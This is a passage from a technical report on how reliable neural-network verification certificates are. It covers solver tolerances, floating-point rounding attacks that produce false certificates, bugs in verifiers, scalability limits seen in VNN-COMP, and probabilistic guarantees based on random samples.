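Solvers calculate with a limited number of digits, so they accept small errors. Gurobi's *Tolerances and User-Scaling* gives the default limits on these errors for the solver that SMiLE uses. A solution may break each constraint by up to 0.000001, and a whole-number variable may differ from a whole number by up to 0.00001. For example, x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0.0000000001 contradict each other, but Gurobi can accept x = 0 as a solution to both. The limits are absolute, so their effect depends on the units of the problem. In SMiLE's search, this kind of error is safe because it can only make the reported bound too high.

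The requirement γ > 0 causes more trouble, because solvers of this kind accept constraints with ≥ but not with >. With γ ≥ 0 instead, the exact monotonicity rule would always give the search a solution, because a pair of identical inputs with identical embeddings has γ = 0. The bound could then never reach zero, but it did for all nine networks in the 2026 monotonicity experiment. Unless the solver made an error, the program must have used a small positive threshold or a looser rule than the printed one.

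With a threshold c, the search looks only for violations γ ≥ c, so an "infeasible" result proves only that every violation is below c. Suppose a network predicts prices in billions of dollars, c is 0.00001 (10,000 dollars), and the worst violation is 0.000005 (5,000 dollars). The solver correctly finds no solution and the program reports U = 0, but the search has proved only a bound of 10,000 dollars. If the network predicted prices in thousands of dollars, the violation would be 5, and the search would find it with the same c. Developers can also tighten the output limits by c before the search, so that an "infeasible" result proves the original rule.

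The big-M constants can cause errors in both directions. Gurobi gives the example x ≤ 1,000,000 · y, where y is binary and x should be 0 when y is 0. The solver accepts y = 0.0000099999 as 0, which lets x reach 9.999. If x can never exceed 1,000, the modeller can use 1,000 as the constant, and the same value of y then lets x reach only about 0.01.

SMiLE uses constraints like this to handle auxiliary models whose limits cross. With M = 1,000,000, an embedding number could exceed its upper limit by 10, and the resulting false violations could keep the bound above zero. If M is too small, the search excludes embedding numbers more than M above their lower limit, as well as every input at which the limits cross by more than M. Either exclusion can produce a false zero. Francobaldi and colleagues use a fixed M but don't give its value or the solver's tolerances. Bounding the auxiliary models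 over the whole domain would give a safe M.

Numbers of very different sizes can also make a solver fail outright. Gurobi shows this on a linear program with 2,172 variables by multiplying or dividing the variables' units by random factors, which shouldn't change the optimal value. With factors of up to ten million, the solver still found the right value but gave several warnings. With factors of up to a hundred million, it stopped almost immediately and reported "Infeasible or unbounded model". A training program that treated this message as proof of infeasibility would set its bound to 0.

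SMiLE's features usually run from 0 to 1, so its optimization problems should be much less prone to numerical error. Gurobi recommends keeping the coefficients within six orders of magnitude. It suggests tightening the feasibility tolerance to 10⁻⁹ to diagnose borderline cases, but its *Solver Parameters to Manage Numerical Issues* warns that changing tolerances generally doesn't fix numerical problems. An older Gurobi manual states that the solver can't prove mathematically that its solution to a mixed-integer problem is optimal.

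Francobaldi and Lombardi adapted the first version of SMiLE to these tolerances. Their repair step aims for a slightly stricter rule than the property, so that a repaired point still obeys the property if the solver is slightly off. They found this unnecessary in practice for linear rules but crucial for rules that forbid two labels together. With M = 100, for example, a solver error of 0.00001 lets a label's logit reach 0.001, so the network predicts the label while the solver treats it as absent.

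They argue that the search itself needs no correction because tolerances can only add solutions. This is true of the constraints, but Gurobi notes that its solver doesn't deliberately look for the extra solutions. The argument also doesn't cover rounding errors in the solver's calculations. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave robust handling of floating-point errors to future work.

### Real numbers and rounded numbers

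Even a perfect solver would prove the property only for a network that calculates with real numbers. A deployed network almost always uses floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of binary digits. It rounds after nearly every operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations.

Single precision, a common format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits, so it rounds 2^24 + 1 to 2^24. Calculated from left to right, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 therefore gives 0, while 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 gives 1. Double precision gives 1 in both cases. Graphics processors add many numbers in parallel, and the order can vary with the hardware and software, and even from run to run.

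Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, turned such differences into an attack on networks trained for robustness on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used MIPVerify, an exact verifier that relies on Gurobi, and worked as follows:

1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just certify it.
2. Find the permitted change that brings the image closest to another class.
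3. Add random changes of about 0.0000002 to small patches of the result until the running network changes its prediction.

The final image is still within the permitted range, so it is a real counterexample to a property the verifier had certified. Jia and Rinard tried five ways of computing the network's convolutions on CPUs and GPUs. Each method rounds differently, so each needs its own search for counterexamples. They also showed that an attacker who can choose the weights and architecture can exploit rounding errors to make CROWN, a bound-propagation verifier, give wrong results.

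Zombori and colleagues (2021) attacked the verifier's calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) say in *No Soundness in the Real World* that the attack exploits numerical errors in the mixed-integer solver, and that verifiers based on sound bound propagation don't share this weakness.

These attacks use borderline cases, so a cautious verifier might leave enough slack to absorb the rounding. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested this on a certifier that multiplies the largest allowed input change by a cap on the network's sensitivity, and certifies an image if the winning class leads by more than the product. Because the cap holds for all inputs, the product usually overestimates the real effect of the change. The certifier also calculates with exact fractions and has a formal proof of correctness.

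Murray still found false certificates for all three networks he tested, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows the maximum distance allowed between the two images in each counterexample.

| Format of the running network | Allowed distance between the images |
|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.0004 to 0.009 |
| 32 bits | 0.00000004 to 0.000002 |
| 64 bits | 10^−16 to 5 × 10^−15 |

At 32 bits, these distances are far too small to matter in practice, since the certifier normally allows distances of 0.141 to 0.3, depending on the dataset. Murray also searched at those larger distances, starting from ordinary test images, and found no false certificates. The search could have missed some, but the danger from rounding looks small for naturally trained networks. But the certifier never checks that the rounding errors are small, and someone who supplies the network can make them large.

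### Networks built to exploit rounding

Szász and colleagues hide harmful behaviour in a network so that it appears only on certain computers. A simplified example shows how this can work. Suppose x is 1 for one racial group and 0 for everyone else, and a hiring network obeys a fairness rule with ε = 0.2. An attacker adds the term

> 5 · ReLU(x − t), where t = 2^24 + 1 − 2^24

In real arithmetic, t is 1, so the term is 0 for everyone and an exact verifier correctly certifies the network. If the employer's computer adds the numbers from left to right in single precision, t is 0 and the term raises one group's score by 5. If race has no other effect on the score, the violation is 4.8.

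A reported bound of zero can be wrong because the verifier analyses a different calculation from the one the network performs. Using more digits in the verifier doesn't remove that difference. Outward-rounded intervals always contain the exact result, but a computer that adds the numbers in another order may get a result outside them. Szász and colleagues attacked several well-known verifiers and got wrong results from all of them.

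Murray's simpler attack added a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and changed the output biases to cancel it. In real arithmetic, this has almost no effect on the network. But single-precision numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so rounding destroys much of the detail in the hidden values, and subtracting the constant later doesn't restore it.

On MNIST, accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. The table shows how many certificates Murray disproved at the usual distances, using ordinary 8-bit images.

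| Dataset | Constant added | False certificates | Share of certified images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 | 7.9% |

The search could miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher. A developer who trains and certifies a network in-house has little reason to fear such an attack, but a buyer who receives a network and its certificate from someone else has more reason to.

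### Bounds that include rounding

Murray keeps the proof for real numbers and adds a separate bound on how far rounding can move the outputs. This bound has to cover every input within the allowed distance, because the attacked image may have larger rounding errors than the original. The winning class must then lead by enough to cover both the effect of the input change in real arithmetic and the rounding errors.

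The new check rejected every certificate Murray had disproved. It takes milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It lowered certified accuracy only slightly except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's behaviour in double precision before deployment recovered most of the loss. ERAN, the only other public tool Murray knew of for this purpose and for networks of this size, certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks as released. Murray's method covers only fully connected networks with activation functions that need no rounding, such as ReLU, and assumes that the computer follows standard rounding rules.

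The same approach would work for SMiLE. If rounding moves each output by at most r, it changes the difference between two outputs by at most 2r, so the running network satisfies

> violation ≤ U + 2r

Clipping makes r much easier to bound than in an ordinary network. Max and min return one of their inputs unchanged, so they add no rounding error. The clipped embedding lies within the limits that the auxiliary models computed, whatever errors the backbone makes, so only rounding in g and the auxiliary models can affect the guarantee. The exception is an overflow in the backbone that produces "not a number", which clipping may fail to catch.

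In the digit task, each auxiliary output is a sum of 784 products and a constant. A standard error bound for single precision limits the rounding error to about 0.005% of the sum of the terms' absolute values, in whatever order the computer adds them. If the absolute values add up to 20, the error is at most about 0.001. If the absolute values of the weights in g add up to 5, r is about 0.005, plus a tiny error from g itself. Training for ε = 0.98 instead of 1 would comfortably cover 2r. An attacker could make r large by choosing huge auxiliary weights, but this would show up in the calculation.

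Another remedy is to replace floating-point numbers. Jia and Rinard suggest quantised networks, which use a small set of fixed values, and Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic with a bounded rounding error. In both cases, the verifier has to analyse the network in its new form.

### Errors in the verifier

A bug in the verifier can also produce a wrong answer. Testing for bugs requires problems with known answers, especially networks with a known counterexample, since a verifier that certifies one of them must be wrong. Zhou and colleagues built SoundnessBench for this purpose. The 2025 verification competition, VNN-COMP, included a similar benchmark, SAT-ReLU, with 50 networks that have a counterexample and 50 that don't.

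α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, made no mistakes on SAT-ReLU in the competition. But both first ran attacks on the network, which may find a counterexample before the proof method even starts. Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, switched the attacks off and ran five verifiers on nine of the 100 networks, with five minutes for each. One of the five was their own tool, JET, which rounds every interval outward and runs on graphics processors. The table counts the answers.

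| Verifier | Correct | Wrongly certified | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| α,β-CROWN, graphics processor | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT, both | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, graphics processor | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou, ordinary processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, both | 2 | 0 | 7 |

The wrong certificates matter because an attack can miss a well-hidden counterexample, and then only the proof method can prevent a false certificate. Nine networks are too few to estimate an error rate, and Tsao and Talbot don't show whether rounding, a programming mistake or the changed settings caused the errors. Marabou made no errors here, but they note that SoundnessBench has raised doubts about it too.

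The results also show that careful rounding can limit what a tool solves. PyRAT guarantees sound rounding only on ordinary processors, and switching between rounding modes there is so slow that PyRAT solved just one problem. Both of JET's correct answers were counterexamples, so it didn't prove any network safe.

Tsao and Talbot also criticise Gurobi because, on a robotics problem with sines and cosines, three of the six values it returned lay outside intervals that a rigorous solver had proved to contain a solution. But the gaps were only about 10^−14, far smaller than Gurobi's stated error tolerances. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate, but doesn't show that it would miss a counterexample large enough to matter.

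### What proof checking adds

Developers can ask a large solver for a proof that a small, separate program checks, so they don't have to trust the solver. If a set of linear constraints is contradictory, some weighted sum of them gives an impossible statement. For example, adding 0.0000000001 ≤ x and x ≤ 0 gives 0.0000000001 ≤ 0. The checker only has to multiply and add fractions, which it can do exactly, so tolerances no longer matter. For branch and bound, which splits the problem into parts, the checker needs one contradiction for each part that isn't split further and has to confirm that these parts cover every case.

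SMiLE's search is small enough to make this realistic. The digit task has 17 binary variables, so branch and bound ends with at most 2^17 = 131,072 parts. Exact solvers have been less practical for networks in general. Jia and Rinard reported in 2020 that exact mixed-integer solvers performed poorly and that researchers hadn't yet applied them to neural networks.

A checked proof shows that the solver answered the problem correctly, but the problem may not describe the network accurately. If M is too small and excludes every counterexample, the proof of infeasibility will still pass the check. The certifier Murray tested had an even stronger formal guarantee, yet it issued false certificates because its theorem holds only for networks computed in real arithmetic. Murray checked his own theory with a proof assistant, but the program that runs the checks is a separate, unverified Python implementation.

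### The certificate must match the deployed network

A bound is valid only for the weights it was calculated from. SMiLE's printed algorithm changes the weights in a repair after the final search, so any positive bound it reports was calculated from the old weights. For example, if the search gives a bound of 0.05 and the repair creates a violation of 0.12 on another pair, the reported bound is too low.

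Changing the weights after verification can also invalidate the certificate. If the proof covers every weight, as with α,β-CROWN, even light fine-tuning on new data invalidates it. SMiLE's proof leaves out the backbone, so developers can fine-tune that part and keep the certificate if they freeze the rest.

Quantising a network after certification can make a bound of zero wrong, because it usually changes all the weights. Suppose a SMiLE network has a single embedding number, its interval has width 1, and g multiplies the number by 0.2. Two outputs for the same input can then differ by 0.2, the most that a rule with ε = 0.2 allows. An 8-bit format that covers −2 to 2 has steps of 1/64, so it rounds 0.2 to 13/64, or about 0.203, and the bound rises from 0 to at least 0.003. Developers can avoid this by quantising the network first and certifying the result, or by leaving enough margin in ε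 to cover the change.

Changes to preprocessing can invalidate a certificate even if the weights stay the same. In SMiLE's digit task, pixels run from 0 to 1, so δ = 0.1 allows a change of 10% of the full brightness range. If a new version of the software scales pixels to run from −1 to 1, the same change in brightness becomes 0.2, twice the certified limit. Pixels in the darker half of the range also become negative, which puts them outside the certified domain.

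Feature values outside the domain are easier to handle. Developers can add a step that sets any value above its certified range to the upper limit and any value below it to the lower limit. This never moves two inputs further apart or reverses their order, so a certificate for robustness, fairness or monotonicity covers every possible input. Predictions for inputs outside the domain may still be inaccurate, because the network receives the limit instead of the actual value.

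## How large a network can be certified, and what remains when it cannot?

The number of parameters (weights and biases) is a poor guide to whether a network can be certified. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* included VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Yet Francobaldi's exact searches, described earlier, could take more than five minutes on networks with fewer than 72 ReLU neurons in the backbone. The computation required depends not only on the size of the whole network but also on how much of it the verifier analyses, how many inputs it has, how many copies of it the property compares, and how wide a region the proof has to cover.

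### What sets the cost

The number of combinations of active and inactive neurons that the verifier may have to consider grows only with the number of neurons it analyses. The other neurons still add to training and prediction time.

The number of inputs matters most for methods that split the input domain, while the number of neurons matters more for methods that split on neurons.

Verifying a relational property exactly requires encoding the network's neurons once for each run being compared. Banerjee, Xu and Singh note in *Scalable Relational Verification and Training for Deep Neural Networks* that an exact program for k runs of a network with n ReLU neurons needs up to k · n integer variables, and that the time to solve it grows exponentially with that number. For a collision-avoidance network with 300 neurons, comparing two runs raises the number of combinations of active and inactive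 neurons from 2^300 to 2^600.

Checking each run separately takes much less time but can make a true property impossible to prove. Suppose an attacker adds the same change d, between −1 and 1, to two images, and the network's margins for the correct classes are 0.5 + d and 0.5 − d. The network can misclassify either image, but the average margin is always 0.5, so no single change makes it misclassify both. RACoon, Banerjee and colleagues' verifier, searches for weighted averages of this kind and tightens the bounds for all runs together.

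With a wider input region, more neurons could be either active or inactive. Suppose a neuron gives each of 784 pixels a weight of 0.01 and its input is currently 0.5. If one pixel may change by up to 0.1, the neuron's input stays between 0.499 and 0.501, so the neuron is always active. If every pixel may change by up to 0.1, the input ranges from −0.284 to 1.284, and the verifier has to consider both possibilities. Global properties are the extreme case because they cover the whole input domain.

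### What limits SMiLE's search

Francobaldi and colleagues say that SMiLE scales well with model complexity. This is true of its search by design, because the search leaves out the backbone. Their experiments on relational properties used small networks on a single Apple M3 Pro computer, so they didn't test SMiLE at scale. We calculated the parameter counts below from the published layer sizes.

| Task | Inputs | Backbone parameters | Parameters in the search |
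|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | 1 | 5,432 | 665 |
| Digits | 784 | 19,360 | 12,569 |
| Fairness | 12 to 100 | 1,736 to 4,552 | 193 to 897 |

The search slows down with more complex auxiliary models and more inputs. A longer embedding also makes it harder, and large networks usually have long ones. VGGNet16 has 150,528 inputs and passes 4,096 numbers to its last layer. Two linear auxiliary models for it would have about 1.2 billion weights, nine times as many as the network, and the search would need 8,193 binary variables.

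An extra layer could shrink the embedding to eight numbers. The auxiliary models would then have 2.4 million weights, and the search would be feasible because it would need only 17 binary variables, as in the digit task. But for robustness, the box-width condition would keep the output within ε of a linear function of the pixels, so if ε is small, most of what the 138 million parameters can compute would be lost.

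### The largest networks in the competitions

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists the same largest sizes as the 2026 report. The table shows several of the benchmarks and their average time limits per problem in 2026.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16, image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes |
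| cGAN, image generator | up to 68 million | 5 | 17 minutes |
| TLLVerifyBench, lattice networks | up to 67 million | 2 | 10 minutes |
| Collins Aerospace | 1.8 million | 1.2 million | 1 hour |
| ViT, vision transformers | up to 76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 2 minutes |

These are the sizes of the problems the organisers set. A tool that runs out of time scores nothing, so a large network on the list doesn't mean anyone proved its properties. The regions also differ greatly in width. For VGGNet16, the easiest problems let one pixel change and the hardest let all 150,528 change. All of them concern only small changes to particular images.

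Competition problems can now also compare several runs of one network, which the previous file format couldn't express. One of the new 2026 benchmarks tests monotonicity on the ACAS Xu networks.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, are harder to bound than ReLU networks of the same size. Their attention layers multiply values that both depend on the input, and interval arithmetic gives loose bounds on such products. If x lies between −1 and 1, interval multiplication puts x · x between −1 and 1, although a square is never negative. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN can analyze transformers, so the main difficulty is getting bounds tight enough to prove anything.

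The ViT benchmark therefore uses two small transformers, with two and three layers and three attention heads each. It also replaces layer normalisation, which divides by a quantity that depends on the input, with batch normalisation, which uses fixed numbers after training. The networks classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The problems let each colour value change by one of its 255 steps, and they exclude most images that an attack can break or that simple bound propagation can certify. This leaves problems near the limit of what tools can verify, so the share they solve would understate the share of all images they can certify.

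As of October 2026, the open-weight language model Mistral Large 4 has about 1.05 trillion parameters, about 7,600 times as many as VGGNet16 and 14 million times as many as the larger vision transformer. Even at one byte per parameter, storing the model would take 1,050 gigabytes of memory before a verifier computed any bounds, while the graphics processor that most competition teams used has 24 gigabytes.

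### Properties without a formula

More computing power would not be enough, because a verifier needs the conditions Q and R as formulas, and there are no agreed formulas for most of what people want from a language model. For the rule that a model must not help anyone carry out a cyberattack, Q would have to pick out every request for such help, in any language and wording, and R would have to separate harmful answers from harmless ones. The same explanation of a software fault can help an attacker or the engineer who repairs it.

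Developers could train a second network to judge answers and define R as a low harm score. The property would then be precise, but a bound of zero would prove only that the judge never gives a high harm score. A harmful answer that the judge scores low would still satisfy the property. The verifier would also have to analyse the judge along with the model.

Small text benchmarks define their input domain precisely by representing text as a few numbers. The networks in safeNLP, a sentence-classification benchmark, have about 4,000 parameters and 30 inputs. A verifier can cover every point in a box around the 30 numbers that represent a sentence. But the box can include points that match no sentence and leave out a clear paraphrase of the original.

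The cGAN benchmark handles a similar problem for images. No formula defines "all photographs of a car ten metres ahead", so its designers use a network that generates such pictures, given the distance to the car and four numbers for the surroundings. A second network estimates the distance using only the picture. The verifier treats the two as one network with five inputs and checks that the estimate stays close to the given distance. The proof covers only pictures that the first network can generate, and real photographs may differ from them.

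Some rules for language models do have exact formulas, such as requiring an answer to follow a fixed data format or avoid every word on a list. These rules concern only the output, so a program can enforce them while the model runs, which takes far less work than proving in advance that the model will follow them.

### Properties that hold by construction

Some network designs satisfy a property whatever weights training produces. If all the weights are zero or positive and all the activation functions are increasing, the output can't fall when an input rises, because every step preserves the order. V* is then 0 from the first training step, so no search or bound is needed. The guarantee holds for a network of any size and for inputs far outside the training data.

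For ReLU networks, the guarantee holds despite the rounding errors that can invalidate other certificates. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so the computed output still can't fall, provided the computer adds the numbers in the same order each time.

Other properties can also be guaranteed by a network's design. A network that never receives the protected feature satisfies individual fairness with ε = 0. Lipschitz networks such as SortNet limit how much a change in the input can change the outputs, which gives robustness. For classifiers that assign several labels, Kong and colleagues mention output layers that keep the labels consistent. For example, if every picture labelled "dog" must also be labelled "animal", the output layer can set the "animal" score to the higher of the two scores, so "dog" never scores above "animal".

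A new rule usually needs a new design, and some designs exclude useful functions. The slope of a ReLU network with no negative weights never decreases as its input rises, so it can't represent the two-neuron network from the branch-and-bound example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1), which increases and then levels off. Some monotone network designs therefore change the activation functions too.

### Correcting outputs at run time

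Developers can also leave the network unchanged and correct its outputs before anyone uses them. Francobaldi and colleagues cite several such methods, including a filter for controllers. The network can be any size, because the correction program needs only its input and output. If the program is correct, every output of the combined system obeys the rule, even on unanticipated inputs.

For many rules, the correction can only improve accuracy. Suppose a forecast must lie between 0 and 100, the network predicts 104, and the true value is 97. Moving the prediction to 100 cuts the error from 7 to 3. Moving a prediction to the nearest allowed point never takes it further from the truth if the true value obeys the rule and the allowed set is convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Rules that forbid combinations of labels don't give a convex set,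 and correction can then be very slow, as in the earlier comparison with SMiLE.

Relational properties cause a different difficulty, because a single answer can't violate them. For fairness with a yes-or-no protected feature, the program can run the network on each applicant twice, once with each value of the feature, and return the average score. Both versions of the applicant then get the same score, so the rule holds exactly, but each applicant requires a second run.

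Monotonicity over a continuous range has no such remedy, because each input would have to be compared with infinitely many others. A program could keep each new answer consistent with its earlier ones, but then an applicant's score might depend on who applied first.

Correction also gives no information about the network itself. If a network breaks the rule on every input, its corrected answers will all be allowed but may all be useless. Developers therefore need to record how often the program changes an answer and by how much.

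### Guarantees from random samples

Kong and colleagues could train their certificate V on certified bounds only up to five dimensions, so for larger systems they use random samples. The method works as follows:

1. Train V by ordinary means, then fix all its weights except those in the last layer.
2. Draw N random states from a chosen distribution.
3. Solve a linear program for last-layer weights that satisfy every condition on V at all N states and give the highest provable probability of success.

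The program can change only the last layer's weights, because the conditions are linear in those weights. If it could change other weights too, the problem would no longer be linear and the theorem behind the guarantee would not apply.

The guarantee involves two small numbers. Let η be the probability that a new random state violates a condition, and let τ be the chance that the samples were misleading. If the linear program chooses d weights and

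> N ≥ 2 · (ln(1/τ) + d) / η

then, with probability at least 1 − τ, the states that violate any condition have a total probability of at most η.

For a fixed network, if more than a share η of inputs broke the rule, N independent tests would all pass with probability less than e^(−ηN). A million passed tests therefore put the violating share below about 0.002%, with a one-in-a-billion chance of error. The linear program fits its weights to the samples, which makes the tests easier to pass, so it needs extra samples for each weight it chooses.

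Neither formula contains the number of inputs or the size of the network. For a ten-dimensional system, Kong and colleagues used τ = 10⁻⁹ and one processor thread:

| Samples | Time | Largest violating share |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.5 seconds | 0.13% |
| 1,000,000 | 94 seconds | 0.013% |

In five dimensions, the method took 2.8 seconds with 100,000 samples, while training on certified bounds took 31.7 hours. The version for a fixed network would work even for a language model, if developers could draw realistic prompts at random and a program could check each answer. This may be enough assurance when inputs come from a known distribution and rare failures are tolerable.

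Unlike U = 0, a sampling guarantee allows violations on a small set and does not limit their size, so it gives no certified upper bound on V*.

With a million samples, the ten-dimensional system has a reported success probability of 99.9994%, but Kong and colleagues acknowledge that this figure holds only if the conditions are also met on the uncovered set. The one-in-a-billion chance of error applies to the size of that set, not to the safety of the system.

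A violating region that fills a small share of the domain can also be wide. If the samples are uniform and the region is a cube with 0.013% of the domain's volume, its sides would be about 1% as long as the domain's in two dimensions and 41% as long in ten.

Some competition tools also provide weaker guarantees. NNV offers a probabilistic method for networks too large for its other techniques. SobolBox searches for extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if the extremes it finds stay within the limits. Its developer describes these results as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search may miss the true extremes.

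All sampling guarantees depend on the distribution that supplied the samples. If conditions change after deployment, the probability that an input falls in the uncovered set may rise well above η. An attacker chooses inputs instead of drawing them at random, and needs to find only one point in that set.
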